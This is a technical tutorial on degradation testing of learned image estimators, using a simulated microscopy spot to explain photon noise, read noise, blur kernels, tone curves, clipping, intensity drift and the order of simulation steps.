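# Testing learned image estimators on degraded images: photon noise, blur, intensity drift, banding and missing data

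## What a degradation test measures

A learned estimator is a neural network or other trained model that maps an image to a quantity or label, such as the position of a molecule in a microscope frame, the speed of water in a channel, or the crop in a field. Many estimators also estimate their own uncertainty. Developers tend to train and score them on good images, but images in use are often worse because light levels fall, focus slips, detector gain drifts, or a faulty link drops a few lines of the frame. In a degradation test, the tester takes images for which the correct answers are known, degrades them by known amounts, and records how the estimator's output changes.

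A degradation is a defined operation that lowers the quality of an image without changing the correct answer, and its severity is the strength of that operation. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a degradation as an operator that acts on a clean reference image and has its own parameters and severity index. Physical units are better than an index where they exist, because "1.5 pixels of blur", unlike "blur, level 3", means the same thing in every laboratory.

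### The running example

Localisation microscopy builds a sharp image from thousands of frames, each showing only a few glowing molecules. Every molecule appears as a small fuzzy spot, and software finds the spot's centre to a fraction of a pixel. One such spot is the example used throughout.

The spot is a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ = 1.3 pixels, which makes it about three pixels across at half its height. The camera detects N = 1,000 photons from it on average. If the centre lies at (x₀, y₀), the expected count in the pixel centred on (x, y) is

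$$\mu(x,y) = N\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{x+\frac12-x_0}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{x-\frac12-x_0}{\sigma}\right)\right]\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{y+\frac12-y_0}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{y-\frac12-y_0}{\sigma}\right)\right] + b$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b is background light, zero unless a test adds some. The two brackets give the share of the spot that falls on that pixel. With the spot centred on a pixel, that pixel expects about 90 of the 1,000 photons and each of its four nearest neighbours about 68. The actual count in each pixel is a random draw around μ, and this is photon noise.

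A network takes the image and returns estimates of x₀, y₀ and the brightness N, each with a standard error. The true value of N is the average photon count, 1,000, not the count in a single frame, which will typically be a few dozen higher or lower.

Speiser, Müller and colleagues (2019) introduced one such network, DECODE, in *Teaching deep neural networks to localize single molecules for super-resolution microscopy*. It reports the position and brightness of each molecule, with a standard deviation for each value. In *Deep Learning for Localization Microscopy in 2D and 3D*, Goldenberg, Xiao and Shechtman (2026) count DECODE among the field's widely used tools. In *Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities*, Schodt (2024) used a set-up even closer to the example, with a single Gaussian spot of 1.05 pixels and 100 photons in an image 8 pixels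 square.

Both networks learned from simulated images, since nobody can know the true position of a real molecule to a hundredth of a pixel. Degradation tests are easy to run because the simulator records the true positions, and they are necessary because real images may differ from the simulated ones. Speiser and colleagues warn that accuracy depends crucially on how well the simulation matches the data, and seven years later Goldenberg and colleagues still list the gap between simulation and experiment as a limit on performance.

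### The basic protocol

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the estimator, make any final adjustment to its stated uncertainties, and freeze it.
2. Run it on test images with known answers at their original quality. This is the clean result, at severity zero.
3. Degrade those same images at a series of rising severities, one kind of degradation at a time.
4. Run the frozen estimator on every degraded copy and compare its errors and its stated uncertainties with the clean result.

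"Clean" means the reference quality, and a clean image need not be noiseless. The 1,000-photon spot already contains photon noise before anyone degrades it.

Using the same images at every severity matters because images differ in difficulty. With a fresh set at each step, part of any change in error would come from which images were drawn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of 16 frozen image encoders for satellite data, also derives the random seed of each corruption from the image's index, so that every method is tested on identical corrupted images. It corrupts the raw pixels before rescaling them with averages from the training set. A model in the field has only those averages to work with, so the test should include the mismatch between them and the degraded images.

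It is easy to unfreeze a model by accident. Many networks contain batch normalisation, layers that rescale the network's internal signals using means and variances from the training images. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced those stored values with values from the degraded images, without using labels or retraining. This reduced a standard network's mean corruption error, a summary error score, from 76.7% to 62.2%. They argue that testing a frozen model one image at a time underestimates performance in many applications, because a dirty lens stays dirty for thousands of frames and a model could adapt to it. That argument is fair, but a model that adapts is a different system from the frozen one, and a result is of little use unless the tester states which of the two was run.

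The same protocol works for quantities as well as labels. *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry* (2025) concerns networks that measure fluid flow from pictures of drifting particles. It adds Gaussian noise of variance 0, 5 and 10 to the test images, then blur of width 0, 2.5 and 5. At each level, it scores three methods of predicting uncertainty, partly by how often a 95% interval contains the true flow. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) tests two kinds of deblurring network on increasing Poisson noise without retraining either. The ordinary network degraded more sharply than the one trained to handle shifts in the data.

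### ImageNet-C

The now-standard pattern comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, released a first version of a benchmark called ImageNet-C, and the paper that replaced it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, fixed the form that others copied. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The types fall into four groups:

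- noise: Gaussian, shot (that is, photon) and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

A tester measures a classifier's error on the clean images and then on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is, and they asked anyone who did so to disclose it. They supplied four other corruptions, one per group, for tuning. Where they could, they also varied each corruption within a severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

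The design is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests on ImageNet-C and several benchmarks derived from it, including one with 10 new corruptions, another with 12 that mimic three-dimensional effects, and corrupted versions of standard datasets for object detection and street scenes.

The old scores are dated, though, because they describe networks trained only on ImageNet's curated photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that newer models learn from billions of web images, where blur, noise and compression are common. They easily found web images that look like ImageNet-C's corrupted ones, and the scores of the models they tested had levelled off near the top of the range. A good score may now mean that a model generalises well, or only that it was trained on similar distortions. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions,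 such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures.

For a measuring instrument, the remedy is instead to record the range of each degradation in the training data, because a test within that range is milder than one beyond it. Speiser and colleagues, for instance, draw the brightness and background of their simulated molecules at random from a wide range. Training on noise is an advantage for a microscope network, and the network does not need to handle unrelated changes such as mosaics.

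### Error and stated uncertainty

ImageNet-C scores classifiers on error alone. If an estimator also outputs an uncertainty estimate, that estimate can be wrong too, and an error score doesn't measure this.

Suppose that on clean images the spot network reports a standard error s for the x position, and that its actual errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The true position then lies within 1.96 s of the estimate in 95% of images. If blur doubles the errors but the network still reports s, that interval contains the true position in only 67% of images. The narrower interval of plus or minus s contains it in 38% of images, down from 68%.

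Another network's errors might also double, but with its stated standard error doubling too. It is as inaccurate as the first network, whose stated standard error stayed the same, but its 95% intervals still contain the truth 95% of the time. The difference matters when the stated errors are used. Measurements are commonly combined by weighting each by one over its squared standard error, which would give a blurred spot from the first network four times the weight it deserves. Speiser and colleagues suggest using the stated uncertainties to discard poor localisations, but that filter would not remove the first network's blurred spots.

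Calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and actual error, has to be measured separately from accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues note that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it gives every image the same probabilities, equal to the overall frequencies of the classes. The same can happen when a program estimates the position of a molecule's spot. Schodt scattered the simulated molecules around the middle of the image with a standard deviation of 2 pixels in each direction. A program that ignored the image and always answered "the centre, give or take 2 pixels" would be perfectly calibrated at every severity. So the tester needs at least two degradation curves, one plotting error against severity and the other plotting calibration against severity.

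### The correct answer must survive

Comparing results on degraded and clean images makes sense only if the correct answer is the same for both, which depends on what the estimator measures. ImageNet-C's elastic stretching and brightness corruptions don't change the correct label for a photograph of a frog. But stretching would move the spot, so the recorded position would be wrong, and changing the brightness would make the recorded value of N wrong.

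Blur and low light can also change the correct answer. A motion blur that smears the spot evenly over five pixels, starting from its true position and trailing to the right, shifts its centre by two pixels, but a smear centred on the true position does not move it. Halving the exposure halves the number of detected photons, so the correct brightness drops to 500 unless the tester divides the image by the known exposure fraction. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* does the equivalent in its Poisson test by drawing counts at a reduced light level and scaling them back up, which increases the noise without changing the mean. Lehmann and colleagues left synthetic cloud out of all their segmentation tests because one of the datasets has cloud as its label, and adding more cloud to the images would have made the labels wrong.

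Degradation can also make an answer impossible to recover from the image even though it is still true. *SwordBench* (2026) drops ImageNet-C's severity 5 because the damage often hides the object altogether. Li and colleagues instead tuned their highest level until either people or a reference model did no better than chance. Leaving such images out loses little when measuring error alone, but they are worth keeping for calibration because an estimator can still respond correctly by reporting a very large uncertainty.

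Machine-learning papers usually classify degradation as covariate shift. In the standard definition, given by Schneider and colleagues, the distribution of images p(x) differs between training and test, while p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given the image x, stays the same. Degradation doesn't always fit this definition. If the camera's gain falls by 10%, a 1,000-photon spot produces nearly the pixel values that a 900-photon spot produced before. The correct answer for that image is still 1,000 photons, so the change counts as a degradation, but the same pixel values now correspond to a different brightness, so p(y|x) has changed. Lehmann and colleagues call their shifts covariate "to the extent that the label remains recoverable". *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement on p(y|x) from the definition. For a tester,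 the safer rule is that a degradation leaves each image's correct answer unchanged.

*Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* sets out a scheme from Castro and colleagues' *Causality matters in medical imaging* that separates acquisition shift (a different scanner or site) from population shift (different patients) and annotation shift (different people doing the labelling). A degradation test simulates only acquisition shift, not changes in the scene or the labels. The scene changes if two molecules overlap in an image given to a network designed for one, and the label changes if one laboratory reports brightness at the peak pixel and another reports the total. An estimator can pass every test of noise and blur and still fail under these changes.

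### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack also alters the image and leaves the correct answer alone, but the attacker searches for the alteration that makes this particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two ideas side by side. For a classifier f and a set C of corruptions c, weighted by how often each occurs in practice, corruption robustness is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

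while adversarial robustness is a minimum over all small additions δ to the image, within a budget b that here has nothing to do with background light:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Photon noise does not depend on the network's weights, so it will almost never produce the one pattern, perhaps invisible to the eye, that would throw the position off by a pixel. An attacker with access to the network can search for exactly that pattern. Success in one test is therefore weak evidence of success in the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, and found that it cut by 41% the rate at which a network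 changed its answer under ordinary disturbances on a small-image version of their perturbation benchmark.

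## Simulating photon noise and blur

Blur arises in the optics, before light reaches the camera, and photon noise arises when the camera counts the light. A simulation that applies them in this order takes about a dozen lines of code. Most mistakes come from running it on an image whose pixel values are not plain photon counts, such as a photograph with a tone curve or a frame that already contains noise.

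### Photon noise

Photons arrive independently of one another. If a pixel expects λ of them, the probability that it counts exactly k is

$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

This is the Poisson distribution, and its variance equals its mean. Since most image files do not store photon counts, the tester chooses a factor η, the number of photons that one unit of pixel value x stands for, draws a count, and converts it back:

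$$y=\frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta}$$

The count has mean ηx and variance ηx. Dividing it by η divides the mean by η and the variance by η², so y has mean x and variance x/η. The signal-to-noise ratio, the mean over the standard deviation, is then

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{x/\eta}}=\sqrt{\eta x}$$

Cutting a pixel's expected photon count to a quarter halves its signal-to-noise ratio, from 10 at 100 photons to 5 at 25 photons. At 4 photons, the ratio is 2.

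In the spot example, the pixel values are photon counts at full exposure, so η is the fraction of the exposure that remains. The expected count at the centre pixel is 90 photons at η = 1 and 3.6 at η = 0.04, where the signal-to-noise ratio is only 1.9. At that exposure, each photon adds 25 to the rescaled pixel value, so a network trained on whole-number counts receives an image made of multiples of 25. A real short exposure would look the same after rescaling.

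For other images, η must be set separately, because a finished image no longer records how many photons made it. *Automated Porosity Characterization for Aluminum Die Casting Materials Using X-ray Radiography* sets η as a conversion factor from grey values to photons, and uses one Poisson draw for the emission, absorption and detection of the X-rays. Merging the three steps is valid because if a Poisson-distributed number of photons each survive with the same probability, the number that survive is also Poisson-distributed. The weak point is η, since a wrong value makes the noise wrong throughout the image.

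Stringer and Pachitariu (2025) test *Cellpose3*, a program that restores microscope images so that other software can outline the cells, on images with simulated photon noise. They rescale each image so that its 1st percentile is 0 and its 99th is 1, multiply by a factor between 0.5 and 80, and draw Poisson noise. For each test image they choose the factor that halves the outlining score. This makes the benchmark sensitive, but the factor is not an exposure. The rescaling also subtracts the background light, so the simulation omits the noise from background photons. A cell 20 photons brighter than a background of 100 should have noise of about 11 photons (√120), but after the subtraction the simulated noise is about 4.5 (√20).

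### Read noise

The camera's electronics add noise of their own when they read out each pixel. This read noise is roughly Gaussian and does not depend on the light. With a standard deviation of r photons, the recorded count is

$$z=\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda)+r\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

This is the Poisson–Gaussian model. The variance is λ + r², so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to λ/√(λ + r²). Read noise hardly matters in bright pixels and matters a great deal in dim ones:

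| Photons expected | Ratio, photon noise only | Ratio with read noise of 2 photons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 25 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |

Lehmann and colleagues use this model for satellite sensors, with a separate η and read noise for each colour channel. As severity rises, they lower η and raise the read noise. This is right in principle when the image is scaled back to its original brightness, because a fixed read noise of r photons becomes r/η in pixel values. If a tester lowers η but leaves the read noise in pixel values unchanged, the dim images will have too little noise.

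A third noise component matters in bright images. It is proportional to the signal and comes from small differences in gain between pixels. *Image Sensor Noise Model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) fits a sensor's noise with this term, a constant term, and one that grows with the square root of the signal. If the gains differ by 1%, the proportional term equals photon noise at 10,000 photons and dominates above that, so it is negligible for a spot whose brightest pixel receives 90 photons on average. The gain differences are the same in every frame, as are the offsets that whole rows or columns share, so redrawing them for each image would be wrong.

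Some simulators replace the Poisson draw with a Gaussian one whose variance follows the signal. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) does so because additive noise makes the calculation easier. The two distributions are nearly identical at an expected count of 100 photons, but four pixels to the right of the spot's centre the expected count is only about one. There the Gaussian draw is negative 16% of the time, which is impossible for a photon count, while the Poisson draw is zero 37% of the time. The spot has many such pixels, so the example needs the Poisson draw.

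### Images that already contain photon noise

All of this assumes that x is noiseless. A recorded frame is not. Suppose a pixel expects λ photons and has counted k. To simulate a fraction q of the exposure, it is tempting to draw a new count from Poisson(qk). The mean comes out right, at qλ. But the variance has two parts, the noise of the new draw and the old noise in k, scaled down:

$$\mathrm{Var}=q\lambda+q^{2}\lambda=q\lambda(1+q)$$

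The correct variance is qλ. At q = 0.5 the resulting variance is 1.5 times too large, so a pixel that should have a mean and variance of 50 has a variance of 75. The image has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a true exposure of q/(1+q), which for q = 0.5 is a third rather than a half. The error is largest for the mildest degradation. It is 10% at q = 0.1, but as q approaches 1, where the image should not change, the variance doubles. A jump at the first step of a degradation curve is therefore a sign of this error.

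Binomial thinning avoids the problem. The tester goes through the recorded photons and keeps each with probability q, which amounts to drawing the new count from Binomial(k, q). The variance is now

$$\mathrm{Var}=q(1-q)\lambda+q^{2}\lambda=q\lambda$$

and in fact the whole distribution is Poisson with mean qλ, exactly as if the shutter had closed earlier. Liu, Yan and Li (2026), in *Matching Particle-Arrival Rates for Low-Count Image Denoising*, use thinning to train a noise-removal network without clean images. They split each frame into the photons kept and the photons discarded, and use either half as the training target for the other. This works because the halves are statistically independent once the true intensity is fixed.

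Thinning is exact only for true photon counts. A camera file holds grey levels, so the tester first subtracts the camera's offset and multiplies by the number of photons per level. The result is rarely a whole number. Liu and colleagues round it at random so that the average is right (3.7 becomes 4 in 70% of cases and 3 in the rest), and they note that this makes thinning approximate. Thinning also shrinks the variance of the read noise from r² to q²r². A real short exposure would have the full r², so the tester adds independent Gaussian noise of variance (1 − q²)r².

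*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) shows how to check that data are counts before thinning them. It uses a public dataset for computed tomography, which reconstructs a slice of the body from X-rays taken at many angles. The dataset has 4,096 photons per detector bin before absorption, but it stores logarithms, so the counts had to be recovered by inverting the formula that produced them. With the right constants, 100% of the recovered values were whole numbers. With a slightly wrong absorption constant, about 10% were, no better than chance.

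That check cannot detect a factor-of-two error, because doubled whole numbers are still whole, and 8,192 photons also passed it. The ratio of variance to mean can detect the error, because doubled counts would have a ratio near 2. The study measured a ratio of 1.06 in bins with expected counts of 20 to 200 photons, which is consistent with 4,096 photons. The ratio rose to 1.81 in the brightest bins, partly because the reference images are imperfect. The study then thinned the counts to 25% and 10% of the original dose.

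When counts are high, scaling the frame and adding noise works almost as well. Multiplying the frame by q gives a variance of q²λ instead of the qλ expected at the lower dose, so the tester adds Gaussian noise with variance q(1 − q)λ. *Effect of Radiation Dose Level on Accuracy and Precision* applies a more careful version to chest X-rays. Noise in a real detector spreads between neighbouring pixels, so the method uses exposures of a uniform field at several doses to measure how the noise divides between coarse and fine detail, then adds noise that makes this division match a real low-dose image.

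A single-photon camera takes thousands of very short frames in which each pixel records only whether it detected light, so the sum over N frames is binomial rather than Poisson. *One Photon, Many Worlds* (2026) simulates a shorter recording by discarding whole frames, and proves that the remaining count is still binomial, with N reduced to the number of frames kept. Thinning the individual detections would give the right mean but too much variance. For a pixel that fires in half of all frames, halving the data this way makes the variance 1.5 times the correct value.

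### Blur kernels

Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights form the kernel h, and the operation is convolution:

$$(h*x)(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}h(u,v)\,x(i-u,\,j-v)$$

The weights add up to one, so blur moves light around without creating or destroying any.

Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. Convolution with a blur kernel multiplies the contrast of each pattern by a factor that depends on its spatial frequency f, the number of stripes per pixel. The table gives this factor for the three common kernels, with sizes chosen so that all three reduce the contrast of stripes 10 pixels apart by almost the same factor. In the table, d is the distance from the kernel's centre and J₁ is a Bessel function, a kind of damped wave.

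| Blur | Kernel | Contrast factor | Stripes 10 pixels apart | Stripes 4 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width w = 1.5 pixels | exp(−d²/2w²)/(2πw²) | exp(−2π²w²f²) | 64% | 6% |
| Motion, length L = 5 pixels | 1/L on L pixels in a row | sin(πLf)/(L sin πf) | 65% | −20% |
| Defocus, radius R = 3 pixels | 1/(πR²) inside a disc | J₁(2πRf)/(πRf) | 62% | −12% |

Gaussian blur weakens fine detail smoothly without completely removing any of it. Motion blur acts only along the direction of movement, where it erases stripes exactly L pixels apart. Slightly finer stripes reappear with bright and dark swapped because the blur multiplies their contrast by a negative factor. Defocus has the same effect in every direction, and the lowest frequency it erases is f = 0.61/R, or stripes 4.9 pixels apart in this case. Testing a network only on Gaussian blur doesn't cover these erasures and reversals,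 so the three types of blur should have separate degradation curves.

The tester can apply Gaussian blur to the example's spot without computing a convolution, because blurring one Gaussian with another gives a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of the two. For a blur of σ = 1.5, the tester replaces σ = 1.3 in the spot's formula with √(1.3² + 1.5²) = 1.98. The expected count in the centre pixel drops from 90 to 40, while the total stays at 1,000. For motion and defocus blur, the tester draws the scene on a grid finer than the camera's pixels, blurs it there, and sums the fine pixels within each camera pixel.

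The finer grid also prevents what tomography researchers call the inverse crime, which is simulating data with the same simplified model that the estimator uses to interpret them. In *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, simulating on a finer grid changed the data by 6% of the size of the noise at a medium noise level and by 31% at a low one. A coarse grid therefore makes the estimator look better than it is, especially when the noise is low.

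These three kernels only approximate the blur of a real lens. *Blind spatially varying PSF estimation for fluorescence microscopy* (Nguyen, Sarron and colleagues, 2026) calculates the kernel from the physics of the microscope. It describes the distortion of the light wave as a sum of standard shapes, such as defocus, and converts this to a kernel by taking the squared magnitude of a Fourier transform. Such a kernel passes no frequencies above a cut-off set by the lens, the pixel size and the wavelength. The simple kernels are adequate for a first curve. Stringer and Pachitariu use only Gaussians of 1 to 10 pixels, though they warn that imaging deep in tissue may need more elaborate blur.

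### Blur first, noise last

The lens acts on the light before the camera counts it, so it can't smooth out noise that does not exist yet. A tester who takes a noisy image and blurs it does smooth out the noise. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, convolution multiplies its standard deviation by the square root of the summed squares of the weights, which for a Gaussian is

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum h^{2}}\approx\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,w}$$

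At w = 1 pixel this factor is 0.28. In a flat area with 100 photons per pixel, the noise falls from 10 photons to 2.8. This is the same relative noise as if the camera had collected over 1,200 photons per pixel.

Blurring the image after adding photon noise makes the test too easy. Gaussian blur does not completely remove any frequency, so a good enough estimator could undo most of the blur and recover the position almost as well as from the unblurred image. It cannot do this when the noise is correctly added after the blur, because undoing the blur would amplify the noise. The mistake is visible in a flat area, where the variance is 8% of the mean instead of equal to it and the fine grain has turned into soft blotches.

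Nguyen and colleagues write the full chain as a single formula that multiplies the specimen by the illumination, blurs the result, draws Poisson counts, adds Gaussian read noise, then rounds and clips to the camera's range. They trained a network entirely on images simulated this way and tested it on 1,290 photographs taken using a deliberately bent mirror. Retraining an older network on their simulation cut its median error on these photographs from 0.93 to 0.48. The retraining also changed the training procedure, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the order of operations, but the result is good evidence that this kind of simulation carries over to a real microscope.

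If only noisy frames are available, it is best to average many frames of the same scene before blurring. If that isn't possible, the tester can blur a single frame and then draw Poisson noise from the result. This adds noise twice, as in the previous section, but the blur removes most of the original noise, so the variance is only 8% too large at w = 1 pixel. The excess is larger for narrower blur, about 40% at w = 0.5 pixels.

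Everything the camera's software does, including sharpening, noise removal and JPEG compression, belongs after the noise in the simulation. Most colour cameras measure only one colour at each pixel, in a mosaic called the Bayer pattern, and their software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads the noise. *An Effective Image Restorer* (2021) therefore simulates photon noise on the mosaic, at averages of 1 to 10 photons per pixel, and makes the colour image afterwards.

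In tomography, more processing steps separate the photon counts from the image. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* adds noise to the simulated detector counts, takes logarithms, and then reconstructs the slice, so the noise is strongest along rays that crossed the most tissue. *Mandible-Specific Noise Reduction in Pediatric Dental CBCT with Simulated Noise* instead adds Poisson and Gaussian noise to finished dental slices, after rescaling each to the range 0 to 255. It acknowledges that the original slices may already be noisy. This method is adequate for the paper's purpose of comparing noise filter settings, but the added noise corresponds to no particular dose because grey levels in a finished slice are not photon counts.

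### Tone curves and other processing

Cameras apply a tone curve, also called gamma encoding, that brightens the dark parts of ordinary photographs, so the stored pixel values are not proportional to light. A pixel that received a fraction u of the maximum light gets a stored value of roughly v = u^(1/2.2). Mid-grey, v = 0.5, therefore corresponds to about 22% of the maximum light.

If white stands for 1,000 photons, mid-grey received about 220, but applying Poisson noise directly to the stored values gives it the noise of 500. The correct procedure is to undo the tone curve, add the noise, and apply the curve again. The noise in the stored values is then almost the same at every brightness, about 0.018 at v = 0.1 and 0.014 at white. Applying the noise directly gives 0.010 and 0.032, which is too little in the shadows and more than twice the correct amount in the highlights. Noise that grows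 strongly with brightness in a tone-curved image is a sign of this mistake.

Blur has the same problem. Where a black and white edge blurs to half the light, the stored value should be 0.73, but averaging the stored values gives 0.5, which represents 22% of the light. Small bright objects lose brightness this way, so a brightness estimator gives values that are too low and appears to fail, although the error is in the simulated blur.

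Medical X-rays are processed more heavily, often in ways that can't be undone. *WE‐UNet* simulates dose reductions of 70% to 90% on chest X-rays prepared for viewing. It notes that their pixel values no longer relate linearly to photon counts, and sets the brightest parts to 5,000 photons. Inferring photon counts from brightness is risky, since bones look bright in a conventional chest X-ray because few X-rays passed through them. Unless the simulation inverts the image first, it gives bones the least relative noise when they should have the most.

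*The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* measured noise in 15 X-rays of a dummy chest, taken at three tube voltages and five exposures. It recorded the mean and standard deviation in windows of 10 by 10 pixels, then fitted a straight line through zero relating the two for each setting. This differs from the square-root law of raw counts, but a measured relation is preferable when processing has made the theoretical one invalid. One weakness is that the method counts anatomical detail within the small windows as noise.

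### Clipping, rounding, borders and seeds

Read noise pushes some dark pixels below zero. Real cameras add a constant offset before digitising so that these values are kept. A simulation that sets them to zero raises the average of every dark pixel by 0.4 times the read noise, or 0.8 photons for a read noise of 2. In an image of the spot 15 pixels square, this adds well over 100 false photons to a true 1,000. The error causes a spike at zero in the histogram and a brightness estimate that rises with read noise. Clipping high values is realistic if it happens after the noise is added and at the camera's true limit. Spots with flat, noise-free tops are correct only for a saturated sensor.

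Empty pixels need a substitute count before the logarithm is taken, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* replaces zero counts with 0.1 photons for real scans and with 1 in earlier tests on handwritten digits. The choice matters at an average of 4 photons per pixel, where 2% of pixels are empty, but is harmless at 100.

Rounding to whole grey levels at the end adds a variance of only 1/12 of a squared level. That is negligible if one level is one photon, but if one level is 20 photons, the added error has a standard deviation of nearly 6 photons. Rounding before the Poisson draw is worse, because it changes an expected count of 0.4 photons to zero. A five-photon spot would vanish, because the expected count is only 0.45 even in its centre pixel. Many programming languages also convert to whole numbers by dropping the fraction, which darkens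 the image by half a level on average. In an 8-bit file, a value of 260 may wrap round to 4 if the tester forgets to clip, leaving black specks inside bright spots.

At the borders, convolution needs pixels outside the image. If the software fills them with zeros, a Gaussian blur of 1 pixel darkens the edge of a uniform image to 70% and the corners to 49%. Fast convolution by Fourier transform often joins opposite edges instead, so light from a spot on the left edge reappears on the right. Lehmann and colleagues mirror the image at its border, which suits farmland that continues beyond the frame. It doesn't suit a spot near the edge, because mirroring returns light that should have left the image. Simulating a larger scene and cropping it after the blur works in all cases. Plotting the error against distance from the border reveals any of these faults.

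A blur kernel with an even number of pixels has no central pixel, so it shifts the whole image by half a pixel. This causes a constant error of 0.5 pixels in the spot's position at every severity above zero. Lehmann and colleagues' motion kernels avoid this because their sizes are all odd (3, 5, 9, 15 and 21 pixels).

Errors with random seeds are harder to notice. If every image gets the same seed, every image gets the same pattern of random numbers, and the noise no longer averages toward zero, even over a thousand images. Training and test noise must also come from different seeds, as they do for the tuning and test images in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*. That study uses only one draw of noise per condition, shared by all its methods, and estimates that this leaves an uncertainty of about 0.05 in a detection score that runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Liu and colleagues average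 their synthetic benchmark over five draws.

### The whole chain

In the pseudocode below, q is the fraction of the exposure that remains, and `repeat` numbers the noise draws for one image.

```
rng = new_generator(base_seed, image_index, repeat)

if the input is a noiseless scene:
    x  = undo_tone_curve(scene)             # light, not display values
    x  = eta * x                            # photons at full exposure
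    x  = convolve(x, kernel / sum(kernel))  # fine grid, wide margin
    mu = crop(sum_blocks(x)) + background   # camera pixels
    k  = rng.poisson(q * mu)
    r_add = r
else:                                       # real frame, in photon counts
    k  = rng.binomial(k_real, q)
    r_add = r * sqrt(1 - q^2)

z     = k + rng.normal(0, r_add)            # read noise, in photons
level = offset + z / photons_per_level
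image = clip(round(level), 0, 2^bits - 1)
```

A uniform scene is a quick test of the code. With 100 photons per pixel, q = 0.25, a read noise of 2 photons, one photon per level and an offset of 100, the image should have a mean of 125 and a variance of 29. A variance of about 2.3 means a 1-pixel blur ran after the noise. For a real uniform frame, a variance of about 35 means the code redrew the counts instead of thinning them.

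## Simulating intensity drift, banding and missing data

Photon noise and read noise are independent from pixel to pixel, so their errors partly cancel when an estimator combines many pixels. Drift, banding and missing data affect whole groups of pixels together, so their errors don't cancel in this way. Suppose a program measures a spot's brightness by adding up all the pixels in a 15 × 15 pixel image. Independent noise of 2 photons per pixel gives the sum a typical error of 30 photons. If each column instead has its own independent offset of the same typical size, the error is typically 116 photons. A 2-photon offset common to the whole image gives an error of 450 photons.

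### Intensity drift

The drift operator multiplies the image by a gain and adds an offset:

$$I'(r,c,t)=g(r,c,t)\,I(r,c,t)+o(r,c,t)$$

Here r and c are the row and column, t is the time or frame number, and g and o vary slowly. A plane or a heavily blurred random image is enough to simulate slow variation in space, and a straight line or an exponential decay is enough for variation in time.

*A BaSiC tool for background and shading correction of optical microscopy images* (Peng, Thorn and colleagues, 2017) uses the same model in reverse to correct microscope images. The gain is a map of the uneven illumination, and the offset is what the camera records in the dark. Each frame of a film also has its own background level, which falls through photobleaching, the gradual loss of fluorescence under light. In six-day films of blood stem cells, a protein called PU.1 became two to five times brighter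 in one cell lineage, but the uncorrected images showed no obvious change.

Lamp ageing, photobleaching and vignetting (darkening towards the edges) all reduce the light, so they belong before the Poisson draw. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) simulates vignetting with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the lens axis, which halves the light at the edge of a 65-degree field of view. Detector gain, which can change with temperature or age, acts on photons already counted, so it belongs after the draw. A 10% loss lowers a pixel's mean signal from 100 photons to 90 in either case, but the noise is 9.5 photons with a dimmer lamp and 9.0 with a lower gain. Stray light also belongs before the draw because it adds photon noise, while a shift in the camera's electronic zero belongs after it because it adds none.

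The correct brightness also depends on the cause of the drift. A 10% drop in detector gain leaves the correct value at 1,000 photons, but a 10% dimmer lamp lowers it to 900 because the camera detects fewer photons. A laboratory that wants the molecule's brightness under a reference lamp would count 900 as wrong in both cases, so the tester has to define brightness first.

A dimmer lamp, a lower gain and a dimmer molecule look the same in a single frame, apart from the slight difference in noise. *Physics-Informed Sequential Reconstruction of Scanning Probe Microscopy Images with Calibrated Uncertainty* (Reddy and Kalinin, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in microscopes that trace a surface line by line, where height readings alone cannot distinguish a real slope from a slow vertical drift of the instrument.

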